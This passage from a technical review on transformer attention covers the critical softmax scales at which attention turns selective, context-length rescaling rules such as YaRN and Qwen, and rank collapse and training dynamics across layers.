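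Let c be the ratio of τ to the threshold. Below the threshold, the earlier formulas for the denominator and the entropy hold. Above it, the logarithm of the denominator is 2c log n to leading order, and the entropy is negligible compared with log n. Initial weights with standard deviation 0.02 give τ = 4.9 at a width of 12,288, so by this count, rows of fewer than about 176,000 nearly orthogonal tokens are selective at initialization.

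Bovier, Kurkova and Löwe derived the limiting distribution of the denominator at every temperature in *Fluctuations of the free energy in the REM and the p-spin SK models*. When τ is below half the threshold, √(2 log n)/2, the logarithm of the ratio of the denominator to its mean is nearly normal, with standard deviation exp(τ²/2)/√n. This is about 10% for 1,000 keys and τ = 1.5. Above half the threshold, the fluctuations are still small but no longer normal, because they come from the few highest scores.

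At the full threshold, Bovier and colleagues proved that the denominator divided by its mean tends to 1/2. The limit is 1/2 because softmax shifts the distribution of scores up by τ², which at the threshold equals the largest score in a typical row. Half of the shifted distribution lies above that score, where a typical row has no scores. The convergence is very slow. The first correction in their theorem lowers 0.5 to 0.26 for a thousand keys and to 0.30 for a million, and there is also a random term of order 1/√(log n).

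Above the threshold, the number of keys whose exponentiated score exceeds y falls off like y^(−1/c). When c is greater than 1, this tail is heavy enough to make the mean infinite, and the largest terms make up a fixed share of the sum. Giorlandino and Goldt give the limiting expected sum of squared weights as 1 − 1/c, which is 0.2 at c = 1.25, 0.5 at c = 2 and 0.9 at c = 10. A row is therefore selective over a wide range of scales above the threshold and freezes only gradually.

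The shares remain random in the limit. *Exponential Random Energy Model* (Jana, 2005) shows that when the energies have double-exponential tails, the shares follow a Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, a standard law for splitting a total into infinitely many random shares. It also notes that the methods carry over to Gaussian energies. Physicists call the entire range above the threshold "frozen", as in *A representation of Gibbs measure for the random energy model*, because the free energy (the logarithm of the denominator divided by the scale, up to sign) no longer depends on the temperature there.

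### The same count for unit vectors

For cosines, the beta density replaces the normal density. Apart from slowly varying factors, about n(1−t²)^(d/2) random keys have a cosine near t, and each contributes exp(κt). The logarithm of the product is

log n + (d/2) log(1−t²) + κt

and it is largest where κ = dt/(1−t²). As κ grows, this best t moves up until it reaches the largest cosine in the row, t*, where the expected number of keys has fallen to about 1. Setting n(1−t*²)^(d/2) = 1 gives t*² = 1 − n^(−2/d), so the critical scale is

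κ_c = d t*/(1−t*²)

This is the threshold Lucibello and Mézard found for associative memories with patterns on a sphere, rewritten for attention. They parametrise it by (log n)/d and divide the scale by d.

When log n is small compared with d, t*² is about 2 log n/d and κ_c is about √(2d log n), which corresponds to the Gaussian threshold τ = √(2 log n). When log n is large compared with d, t* is close to 1 and κ_c grows like d n^(2/d).

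| d | n | Standard scale √d | √(2d log n) | κ_c from the beta density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 41 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 8 | 30 | 35 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 8 | 38 | 50 |
| 768 | 1,000 | 27.7 | 103 | 104 |
| 768 | 100,000 | 27.7 | 133 | 136 |

In 64 dimensions with 1,000 keys, the normal approximation gives a required scale of 30 and the beta density gives 35. Cosines can't exceed 1, so the highest ones lie closer together than the highest of n normal variables, and softmax needs a larger scale to separate them. In 8 dimensions, the scale from the normal approximation is too small by a factor of four.

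The count is correct only to leading order in the exponent, because the exact tail of the cosine has exponent (d−1)/2 instead of d/2. For n = 1,000, replacing d with d − 1 throughout changes the result only from 35.0 to 34.8 when d = 64, but from about 300 to 2,000 when d = 3. In low dimensions, the exact exponent is needed to get the right growth with n.

Lucibello and Mézard also give a general rule that covers both cases. For any rotationally symmetric distribution of patterns, the critical scale is the rate at which the logarithm of the expected number of keys at a given score falls as that score approaches the row's maximum. *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons* (2026) maps the interfering sum in another family of associative memories to a random energy model and finds the same capacity for typical Gaussian patterns by a different method.

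### Random keys in a fixed dimension

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the second limit, in which d stays fixed while n grows. The query is a fixed unit vector, and the keys are independent draws from a distribution on the sphere with positive density at the query.

Let T be 1 minus the cosine between query and key, which is half their squared distance. For small t, the chance that T is below t is about C t^((d−1)/2), where C depends on the density of keys near the query. Softmax gives comparable weights to the nearest key and to keys whose T is larger by no more than about 1/κ. The expected number of keys with T below 1/κ is

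m = C n κ^(−(d−1)/2)

and it is of order 1 when κ is of order n^(2/(d−1)). Bruno and colleagues prove that the row behaves differently below, at and above this scale:

- If κ grows more slowly than n^(2/(d−1)), every single weight tends to zero. If κ still tends to infinity, the k-th largest weight is about exp(−(k/m)^(2/(d−1))) times the largest.
- If κ/n^(2/(d−1)) tends to a positive constant γ, the values κT of the nearest keys converge to a Poisson process, a random scatter of independent points. The expected number of points below y is C(y/γ)^((d−1)/2). If the points are Y₁ < Y₂ < …, the limiting weights are exp(−Y_i) divided by the sum of all such terms. They stay random, and several keys keep a positive share.
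- If κ grows faster than n^(2/(d−1)), the weight of the nearest key tends to 1.

In three dimensions with uniform keys, C is 1/2 and the critical scale is proportional to n. With 100,000 keys and κ = 1,000, m is 50. The nearest key has about 2% of the weight, and the nearest 50 keys together have 63%. Averaged over the Poisson process, the nearest key has 73% of the weight at κ = n and 18% at κ = n/10. The transition from diffuse to frozen attention therefore spans more than a factor of ten in κ.

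In simulations with uniform keys in five dimensions, where the predicted scale is √n, the largest weight, averaged over 100 trials, rose from near 0 to near 1 around the predicted curve. Bruno and colleagues also prove that some kinds of dependence between tokens change the constant but not the exponent 2/(d−1). This holds for correlations limited to nearby tokens and for keys with rotary position embeddings.

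For a head with 64-dimensional random keys, the power law underestimates how fast the critical scale grows. It predicts an increase by a factor of 1.25 when n goes from a thousand to a million, while the beta count gives a factor of 1.67, from 35 to 58. The power law holds only when log n is much larger than d/2, which for d = 64 means far more than 10¹³ keys. It becomes relevant if the keys lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface through the query, because the dimension of that surface then replaces d − 1.

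A layer's output can be close to the query even when its attention isn't selective. According to the theorems, when the value matrix is the identity, the diffuse output differs from the query by a systematic error of order 1/κ and a random error of order √(κ^((d−3)/2)/n). The two errors are of equal order at κ = n^(2/(d+1)). Beyond this scale, in more than three dimensions, the output moves farther from the query because fewer keys average out the noise. With a million uniform keys in five dimensions, the best scale is of order 100, where about 75 keys lie in the softmax window, while the critical scale for selection is of order 1,000.

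### Equally correlated tokens

The logarithmic law comes from a model without any randomness. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, assume that every pair of distinct tokens has the same cosine ρ, strictly between 0 and 1. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so a token's score is κ with itself and κρ with every other token. Its attention weight on itself is

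1 / (1 + (n−1) exp(−κ(1−ρ)))

which is 1/2 when κ is about log n/(1−ρ). For 1,000 tokens this is 7.7 for ρ = 0.1, 13.8 for ρ = 0.5 and 69 for ρ = 0.9. If κ is γ log n and γ is below 1/(1−ρ), each token ends up averaging over all the others, and above 1/(1−ρ) each token attends only to itself.

For ρ = 0.5, the cosine between two outputs tends to 1 below the threshold, 0.8 at it and 0.5 above it. Adding the original unit-length token to the output changes these limits to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues regard both extremes as failures, since attention makes the tokens more alike below the threshold and does nothing above it.

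Unlike the others, this threshold is the condition for a relevant key to outweigh the rest of the row. It assumes that the relevant key has a cosine of 1 with the query and that the other keys all have the same score, so no scale could select among them. If a row contains 1,000 random keys in 64 dimensions and one key identical to the query, the identical key gets half of the weight at κ = 7.3. Without that key, attention doesn't start to select among the random keys until κ is about 35.

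The cosines can all be equal only if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, so Chen and colleagues also treat tokens whose cosines lie between two constants ρ₁ and ρ₂, with 0 < ρ₁ ≤ ρ₂ < 1. When the scale κ is below log n/(1−ρ₁), the widest angle between tokens shrinks, and when it is above log n/(1−ρ₂), each token attends only to itself. The critical scale is still of order log n, but the result no longer gives its exact constant.

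Independent uniform points on a half-sphere don't satisfy this assumption, although the paper gives them as an example, because two such points have a negative cosine with probability 1/4 in the plane and close to 1/2 in high dimension. Tokens that share a large common component do satisfy it, provided the dimension grows at least in proportion to log n. Otherwise, some pairs come arbitrarily close together.

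For Gaussian scores, Giorlandino and Goldt combine a common cosine with random weights. Because a common cosine ρ shrinks the spread within a row by a factor of √(1−ρ), the standard deviation of a single score must reach √(2 log n/(1−ρ)) for the row to become selective. The three laws imply very different growth for longer rows:

| Assumption about the keys | Critical scale | Increase from n = 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
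|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian scores | τ = √(2 log n) | 1.4 times |
| Equal cosines ρ, plus the token's own key | κ = log n/(1−ρ) | 2 times |
| Random unit vectors, d fixed | κ of order n^(2/(d−1)) | 32 times for d = 5 |

### Counting competitors near the top score

Hayase and Karakida derive a critical scale directly from the scores, without assuming any distribution. Suppose a row has a single highest score. Let N(t) be the number of keys, including the top one, whose scores are within t of the highest, and define

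Λ = the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t > 0

Λ is the smallest number for which N(t) ≤ exp(Λt) holds at every gap t, where N(t) counts the scores within t of the maximum. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, N is 2 at a gap of 1 and 3 at a gap of 2. The ratios (log N(t))/t are log 2 = 0.69 and (log 3)/2 = 0.55, so Λ is the larger one, 0.69.

The scale β multiplies all the scores before softmax. Hayase and Karakida prove that if β/Λ tends to zero as the row gets longer, the difference between the two largest weights tends to zero. If β/Λ tends to infinity, the entropy of the weights tends to zero, so nearly all the weight falls on one entry.

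The proof also gives a lower bound on the top key's weight in a single row. This weight is 1/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−β × gap) over all keys. Because N(t) never exceeds exp(Λt), Z is at most β/(β−Λ) for β above Λ, so the weight is at least 1 − Λ/β. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 with β = 2, the bound is about 0.65 and the actual weight is 0.867.

For the other direction, let Δ be the gap at which log N(t)/t reaches its maximum Λ. The N(Δ) keys within this gap each contribute at least exp(−βΔ) to Z, so the top weight is at most N(Δ)^(−(1−β/Λ)). This bound is small if N(Δ) is large and β is well below Λ.

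Each published law corresponds to a different N:

- With equal cosines, N jumps from 1 to n at the gap 1 − ρ, which gives Λ = log n/(1−ρ).
- With independent scores from N(0, 1), N(t) is roughly exp(t√(2 log n) − t²/2). The ratio log N(t)/t is then largest for small gaps, where it is √(2 log n), up to a random factor of order 1 that depends on the spacing of the top few scores.
- With random keys on a sphere of fixed dimension, the closest competitors have gaps of order n^(−2/(d−1)), so Λ is of order n^(2/(d−1)).

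Hayase and Karakida work out the first case and a version of it with clusters. The other two follow from the same definition.

In the clustered version, a query's best key has 9 near-duplicates with cosine scores 0.1 lower, and the 990 other keys have scores 1 lower than the best. Here Λ is the scale needed to separate the best key from its near-duplicates, which is of order (log 10)/0.1 = 23. But the group of ten already holds half of the weight at a scale of about 5. Whether attention is useful at a scale between 5 and 23 depends on whether the near-duplicates carry the same information as the best key. If two keys tie exactly for the top score, Λ is infinite, since no scale can separate them.

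For the same reason, a scale well below Λ doesn't guarantee nearly uniform weights. Hayase and Karakida construct rows in which two keys share all the weight equally in the limit, even though β/Λ tends to zero. If β/Λ tends to zero and N(Δ) also grows without limit, every weight tends to zero.

### Measurements in trained models

To compare scaling rules, Hayase and Karakida write the multiplier as a constant times (log n)^ξ. The Gaussian law has ξ = 1/2 and the equal-cosine law has ξ = 1. Any positive power of n grows faster than (log n)^ξ for every fixed ξ.

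Their first experiment used Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens. They ran it on longer contexts, multiplied the attention scores by (log n/log 8192)^ξ, and measured perplexity (lower means better prediction of the next token) on books and mathematical papers. They varied ξ in steps of 0.5, and on both kinds of text the best value was 2.5 for contexts of 16,384 tokens and 2 for 32,768 tokens.

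The multipliers differ less than the exponents suggest. At 32,768 tokens, ξ = 1 multiplies the scores by 1.15 and ξ = 2 by 1.33. At 16,384 tokens, ξ = 1 multiplies them by 1.08 and ξ = 2.5 by 1.20. The averages come from at most 20 documents per data set and have standard errors of up to 10%, although the same documents appear at every exponent. The experiment shows that this model benefits from a somewhat larger increase than log n provides, but it covers too short a range to establish a growth law.

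In the second experiment, they trained a GPT model with 124 million parameters from scratch, with a separate learned multiplier for each of its 1,024 positions. They fitted a(log n)^ξ to the learned values from position 64 onwards, and the best exponent was 0.40 or 0.50 on both training sets. Between positions 64 and 1,024, log n grows by 67%, while multipliers with these exponents grow by 23% or 29%. On one training set, starting the fit at position 200 instead of 64 raises the exponent from 0.47 to 0.62.

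They then calculated Λ for individual attention rows in both models and estimated how fast it grows with n:

| Model and text | Context | Best exponent for the multiplier | Exponent of Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, books | 16,384 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, books | 32,768 | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, mathematics | 16,384 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, mathematics | 32,768 | 2.0 | 1.74 |
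| GPT-124M, SlimPajama | 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-124M, OpenWebText | 1,024 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The GPT rows are for the end of training and use six positions for both columns, which gives slightly lower multiplier exponents than fitting all positions. The two columns fall on the same side of 1 in every row. Since the second column uses only the attention scores, this is good evidence that score gaps carry information about the right multiplier. The columns agree less closely for the GPT model, where they differ by 0.17 to 0.27.

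Λ also marks the transition within individual rows. When Hayase and Karakida set the multiplier to Λ in each Qwen row, the median top weight was 0.40 to 0.45, depending on the text and length. At half of Λ it was 0.15 to 0.20, and at 1.5 times Λ it was 0.62 to 0.64. These figures exclude rows with exact ties, which made up 7% to 9% of Qwen rows. The theory takes the scores as given, so it can't predict Λ for a new model.

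### Rescaling in practice

Several systems increase the scale with the context length n. YaRN, a method for running a model on contexts longer than its training length n_train, multiplies both queries and keys by 1 + 0.1 ln(n/n_train), so the scores are multiplied by the square of this factor. Qwen multiplies the scores by log n/log n_train once n exceeds n_train. Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) multiplies them by s log n at every length, including during training, and learns s for each head.

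A reasonable aim for these rules is to keep the ratio of the actual scale to the critical scale constant as the row gets longer. The table compares the multipliers for a model trained on 8,192 tokens:

| Rule | At 32,768 tokens | At 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian scores, √(log n) | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Random unit vectors, d = 64, beta count | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Qwen and SSMax, log n | 1.15 | 1.31 |
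| YaRN | 1.30 | 1.63 |

YaRN increases the scores about twice as much as Qwen does, and its multiplier at 32,768 tokens is close to the 1.33 that worked best for Qwen-7B-Chat. Chen and colleagues cite their log n threshold as justification for both rules, although they say YaRN's factor grows like (log n)². Random keys require smaller increases than any of these systems use. A trained model's keys may require larger ones because many have scores close to the top score.

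Models that normalise their queries and keys, such as the one in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, set κ directly as a learned gain times √d_k. For d_k = 64 and random keys, the beta count implies that attention stops being selective at about 410 keys with a gain of 4 and about 4,500 keys with a gain of 5. With a fixed gain, a head that selects among a few hundred random keys becomes diffuse in a longer context, but a small increase in the gain lets it select among many more keys.

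Normalising the keys also changes which dimension matters. Bruno and colleagues point out that the score of a unit token vector is a scale times the cosine between that token and one fixed direction in token space. For random tokens, the relevant dimension is therefore the token dimension d, even if the head's queries and keys have only 64 entries. If the head rescales every key to the same length, the relevant cosines are instead between d_k-dimensional vectors. For 1,000 random keys, the critical spread τ is 3.8 with d = 768 and 4.4 with d_k = 64, so a head with normalised keys needs a scale about 16% larger, relative to the spread of its cosines, to begin selecting.

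## What happens over many layers and in training

With nearly uniform weights, an attention layer gives every query almost the same output, the average of all the values. The tokens entering the next layer are then more alike, and because similar keys get similar scores, that layer's weights are even closer to uniform. Unless something counteracts this, the token vectors become parallel within a few layers, and the network can no longer distinguish positions. Researchers call this rank collapse, because the matrix with one token per row approaches a matrix of rank one.

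### Repeated averaging

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* how fast tokens become alike in a network made only of attention layers. If the tokens differ from a common vector by small amounts of size r, then any two rows of scores differ by order r² in the ways that affect softmax. The values differ by order r, so the outputs for different queries differ by order r³. Ignoring constants, differences of 0.1 shrink to 10⁻³ after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three.

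Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can prevent the collapse. For example, if the value weights are all zero, the tokens pass through unchanged. But a newly initialised network may still collapse. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) therefore keeps the skip connections and replaces attention with exact averaging. Each layer then adds the same vector to every token, so the differences between tokens stay the same while their common part grows. With value weights of variance 1/d, the squared length of the average token doubles in each layer. For 1,000 orthogonal tokens, the average cosine between two tokens reaches 0.5 after 10 layers and 0.999 after 20. If a network of L layers multiplies each layer's output by 1/√L before adding it, the average cosine in this example stays near 0.002 at any depth.

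### Token similarity after one attention layer

Giorlandino and Goldt replaced the assumption of uniform attention with the random energy model. For tokens of equal length with an average cosine of ρ, their formulas for the output of an attention layer, given earlier, imply that the average cosine between two outputs is

ρ′ = ρ / (ρ + (1−ρ)Y)

As before, Y is the average sum of squared weights in a row. As rows get longer, Y approaches 0 below the critical scale and 1 − 1/c above it, where c is the ratio of the row's score spread to its critical value.

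| Score spread relative to the critical value | Y | ρ′ when ρ = 0.1 | ρ′ when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

Attention on its own never makes the tokens less alike, and below the critical scale a single layer makes them parallel. The limit is already a good approximation at n = 1,000 and τ = 1, where two tokens with cosine ρ = 0.1 produce outputs with a cosine of 0.98. The formula ignores the overlap between the weights of different queries, which is about 1/n and matters only when ρ is about 1/n or smaller. For exactly orthogonal tokens, the formula gives 0, but the output cosine is about exp(−τ²).

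The theory predicts that the similarity stays at 1 up to the critical scale and then falls. Simulations with 1,024 tokens showed the same transition but departed from the predicted values near the critical scale. Giorlandino and Goldt attribute this to the non-Gaussian fluctuations of the softmax denominator above half the critical scale. A rough calculation shows that the discrepancy disappears slowly as the number of tokens grows. For c between about 0.58 and 1, Y comes mostly from rare rows in which one key rivals all the others, and it falls approximately as n to the power −(1−c²)²/(4c²). At c = 0.75 this exponent is −0.085, so going from a thousand tokens to a million reduces Y by less than half.

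### Skip connections and normalisation

Now add a skip connection that multiplies the token by α before adding the attention output. Let v be d times the variance of a value weight. For normalised tokens and diffuse attention, two tokens have an average inner product of ρ(v + α²) after the layer, and their average squared length is vρ + α² (both divided by d). It follows that each layer multiplies the ratio ρ/(1−ρ) by

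1 + v/α²

In Giorlandino and Goldt's 60-layer models, v is 0.2, so the ratio grows from the first layer to the last by a factor of about 56,000 for α = 1, 166 for α = 1.5 and 19 for α = 2. The feed-forward layers also contribute, because a ReLU never outputs negative values and so gives all tokens a common component. Iterating Giorlandino and Goldt's equations from orthogonal tokens gives a final average cosine above 0.999 for α = 1, about 0.9 for α = 1.5 and about 0.7 for α = 2.

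These figures assume post-norm, the original design, which normalises each token after every addition. Most current models use pre-norm, which normalises only the copy of the token that enters the layer, so the token's own vector keeps getting longer. The squared length of the common part grows by at most v per attention layer, and the squared differences between tokens don't shrink, so 1 − ρ falls no faster than in proportion to 1/depth, compared with exponentially under post-norm.

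Skip connections don't help above the critical scale, because the random initial weights determine which few keys each query attends to and the skip connection doesn't change the attention weights. Giorlandino and Goldt combine the two failures in a diagram with the initial score scale on one axis and α on the other. The trainable region has a small score scale and a sufficiently large α, and the required α rises with depth. The first layer sets the limit on the score scale, because tokens become more alike with depth, which raises the critical scale in later layers.

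### Experiments with trained and untrained networks

Giorlandino and Goldt tested the diagram on BERT-style models, which learn to fill in masked words, using TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The measured cosines in untrained 60-layer models closely followed the predicted curves. With small initial scores, 60-layer models trained successfully for α = 1.5 and α = 2 but failed for α = 1. With scores 27% above the critical scale, models failed for all three values of α. These models had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause.

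They also trained a model with one layer and one head at several initial scales. With small scales, the entropy of the attention weights started high and fell as the head learned to favour particular tokens, and the test loss fell too. With large scales, the entropy went almost to zero and the model learned poorly. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of five partly fixed this, so the upper boundary of the trainable region depends on the optimiser as well as the initial weights.

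Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found the same two kinds of failure in modern architectures. They replaced the weights inside the transformer blocks of trained language models with random ones, in 156 combinations of architecture, initialisation scheme, scale and random seed. With small initial weights, the tokens of a document mostly collapsed towards a few directions as depth increased. With large ones, the tokens mostly spread out like noise, and different documents became hard to distinguish. Eight trained models from five architecture families showed neither failure. The networks with random blocks kept their trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, so good embeddings don't prevent these failures when the layers are random.

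### Causal models

In a causal model, the token at position i averages only over positions 1 to i. If the tokens are orthogonal and the weights are uniform, the outputs at positions i < j have cosine √(i/j), which is 0.71 for positions 500 and 1,000 but 0.1 for positions 10 and 1,000. The theory assumes that all pairs of tokens have the same cosine, and this fails for early tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt simulated a 50-layer causal model with about 200 tokens and found that the last 50 tokens followed their predictions and the first 50 did not, so collapse in causal models is a property of the later tokens.

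However, the average over the whole sequence hardly changes. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives how token similarity grows when attention averages over earlier positions. When α = 1 and n is large, the formula reduces to multiplying ρ/(1−ρ) by 1 + v, with a causal correction of order (log n)/n. Subtracting the average over earlier positions from the attention weights suppressed the growth at initialisation, which supports this explanation. In the paper's 48-layer post-norm models, collapse also persisted during training. Token vectors grew before normalisation, which shrank the gradients reaching earlier layers, and the loss stayed near that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

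### The gradient paradox

Noci and colleagues proved that the gradients of the query and key weights vanish when all tokens are identical, because changing where a query attends then changes nothing. Giorlandino and Goldt went further and argued that these gradients vanish for long sequences even when the tokens differ. For tokens with equal pairwise cosines, the squared gradient depends on the weights w_j in a row through

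G = Σw_j² − 2Σw_j³ + (Σw_j²)²

G is the sum of the squared derivatives of all the weights with respect to all the scores. The paper's printed formula has a different factor in the last term, which would make the squared gradient negative when the tokens are orthogonal and one key holds all the weight. G is about 1/n for uniform attention and 0 for frozen attention. Just above the critical scale, G averages (1 − 1/c)/(3c) in the long-row limit, and this average peaks at 1/12 when c = 2.

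Below the critical scale, the query and key weights get no gradient in the limit, and above it, attention is stuck on random keys. Yet transformers that start below the critical scale do learn. Giorlandino and Goldt attribute this to the gradient that the embeddings receive through the skip connections from the first training step. Once the embeddings change, the tokens no longer have equal cosines, and the result about vanishing gradients no longer applies.

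The paradox is weaker than it looks, because random tokens never have exactly equal cosines. Their cosines vary by about 1/√d, which adds about 1/d to G, a term that appears in Noci and colleagues' formula for Gaussian tokens. With n = 8,192 and d = 256, this term is 32 times as large as 1/n, so at a fixed width the gradient levels off as sequences get longer. For 1,000 tokens, d = 768 and an initial spread of 0.31, the query gradient is about 30 times smaller than at twice the critical scale. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient need not mean a small update.

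Experiments confirm that skip connections are essential, but they do not show that the embeddings must learn first. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, trained small language models and then gradually reduced the skip strength from 1 to 0.02. The tokens collapsed, and in 17 of 18 networks the query and key gradients fell below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Setting the skip strength back to 1 raised these gradients by a factor of about 10⁷ or more before any weight had changed. In most networks the rank recovered only through the training that followed. However, these networks had already trained for 1,500 steps with full skip connections, so their embeddings were no longer random.

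Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested the role of embeddings more directly by training a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. Fixing the embeddings and the output layer at their final values from the start left the plateau in place, but fixing the embeddings together with the query and key weights almost removed it. The slow step was therefore learning where to attend. Most of their experiments used attention without softmax, so they don't test the vanishing gradient.

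The same experiments show that training can make tokens more alike before it separates them. The average cosine between hidden vectors was low at initialisation and rose to about 0.95 within roughly 50 steps. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the effective number of dimensions of the representations fell during the first 128 steps and then partly recovered.

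### How attention leaves the uniform state

A model can also leave uniform attention with neither embeddings nor skip connections. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a layer that must predict a linear function of the last of T random tokens in d dimensions. Its parameters are one score per position and an output matrix. All scores start equal and the output matrix has no initial overlap with the correct one. Let w be this overlap, and let Δ be the lead of the last token's score over the others. Early in training,

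dw/dt = (1 + Δ)/(√d T) and dΔ/dt = w/(√d T)

At first the gradient with respect to Δ is zero, because attending to the right token doesn't help until the output matrix can use it. The output matrix learns slowly, because the right token has only 1/T of the weight. Learning each then speeds up learning the other, and the solution is w = sinh(t/(√d T)), Δ = cosh(t/(√d T)) − 1. In simulations of this model, the length of the plateau was almost proportional to T√d. In standard two-layer transformers without layer normalisation, it grew approximately as T^0.80 d^1.29.

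A real head must also find the right direction in token space. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed heads that must pick out one marked token in a short sequence. The mark is a combination of a few fixed directions, and the combination changes from sequence to sequence. Before training, a head has an overlap of about 1/√d with each direction. If a direction tends to appear with the same sign, the gradient towards it is nonzero even at zero overlap, and the head learns it in a time that doesn't depend on d. If its sign flips at random, the gradient is proportional to the overlap, so the overlap grows exponentially from 1/√d and the head learns the direction in a time proportional to log d. In a simulation with two heads and d = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant direction after about 1 unit of time. They began to learn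 the flipping one, and to differ from each other, only after about 10.

Xu and colleagues extend this to score matrices whose rank grows with d. When queries and keys share one weight matrix, about d² log d samples are enough, under mild conditions, for the head to develop a clear overlap with the target. With separate query and key weights, the average score first settles quickly. If this phase breaks the initial symmetry, the overlap then grows over about d² log d samples; otherwise, learning stalls. Both theories assume a fixed number of tokens as d grows, so they don't capture the slowdown in long contexts.

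Attention in language models also leaves the uniform state abruptly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random initialisations. When a model learned to continue a repeated sequence, some heads changed from roughly uniform attention to clear patterns, such as attending to the previous token, between two neighbouring checkpoints. When they copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint, it gained most of the new ability, although the rest of the model was unchanged. In their synthetic tasks, longer contexts turned smooth learning into long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss. Adding a bias towards the correct pattern to the attention scores removed the plateau, even in a context where the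 model made no progress without it.

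## Structured embeddings and exceptional inputs

Most of the formulas so far assume token vectors that are independent and spread evenly in all directions. Learned vectors instead share a common mean, which largely cancels in the softmax when it is in the keys. They also vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the space behave as if it had fewer dimensions. The formulas describe typical inputs, but someone who knows a head's weights can construct an input that behaves very differently, even when the weights are random.

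### A mean shared by all keys

Write each key as k_j = m + z_j, where m is the mean of all the keys and z_j varies from key to key. The score is then

s_j = (q·m)/√d_k + (q·z_j)/√d_k

The first term is the same for every key in the row, so softmax cancels it, however large it is. But m raises all the cosines between keys. If m accounts for a share ρ of the average squared length of a key, two keys have an average cosine of about ρ. So the average cosine of 0.27 that Luisto measured among GPT-2's input embeddings is not enough, by itself, to infer how evenly attention spreads its weight.

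Two common designs weaken the cancellation. A head that rescales every key to a fixed length also rescales m, by a factor that depends on the key. If key lengths vary by 9%, as they do for Gaussian vectors with 64 entries, then q·m also varies by 9% instead of being the same for every key. Rotary position embeddings rotate m by a different angle at each position, so q·m depends on the distance between query and key.

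A mean shared by the queries doesn't cancel. If q_i = p + y_i, the mean p adds the same term p·k_j to every query's score for key j, which shifts every row toward the same keys. In trained models, the queries often attend strongly to the same keys. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a softmax model that put 31.6% of its attention on the first of 96 positions, averaged over eight layers and three training runs. An even split would put about 1% there. A large common component in the queries can produce such a pattern, but so can other mechanisms.

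### Effective dimension

Now suppose that the mean is zero but the variance is uneven. Let x and y be independent Gaussian vectors with covariance matrix Σ, whose eigenvalues are the variances along its principal directions. For a fixed y, x·y has variance yᵀΣy, and the average of this quadratic form over y is tr(Σ²). The average squared length of either vector is tr Σ. Dividing gives

mean squared cosine ≈ tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)²

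The ratio tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² is 1/d when Σ = I and 1/r when r directions share all the variance equally. Its inverse, D = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), is therefore an effective dimension. Das and Chaudhari use D, which they call the participation ratio.

The formula replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which is accurate when lengths vary little. The squared length of x is a quadratic form with mean tr Σ and variance 2 tr(Σ²), so its relative standard deviation is √(2/D). The effective dimension D therefore determines both the typical cosine and how well the lengths concentrate.

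In this example, four directions of 768-dimensional tokens hold a given share of the variance, and the other 764 split the rest equally. The last column gives √(d/D), the spread of the scores x·y/√d when the mean squared length is d.

| Share of variance in four directions | Effective dimension D | Typical cosine | Score spread τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (even spread) | 768 | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 281 | 0.060 | 1.7 |
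| 25% | 61 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 16 | 0.25 | 6.9 |

In the last row, lengths vary enough that the cosine formula is only a rough approximation, and the exact root-mean-square cosine is 0.22. The spread of 6.9 is well above 3.7, the value at which a row of 1,000 Gaussian scores becomes selective. Four strong directions can therefore make attention selective without changing the scaling factor.

These spreads apply to a layer that compares token vectors directly. In a new head with independent random query and key weights, the variance of one query's scores across keys is gᵀΣg, where g is a Gaussian vector that depends on the weights and the query. Its mean is proportional to tr Σ, so uneven variance leaves the average squared spread unchanged. Its relative standard deviation is √(2/D), which is 35% for D = 16, so some rows are considerably sharper than others. Training can then align the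 weights with the strong directions and increase the spread. (For the closest keys in a very long row, the local dimension around the query matters instead of D.)

### How uneven learned embeddings are

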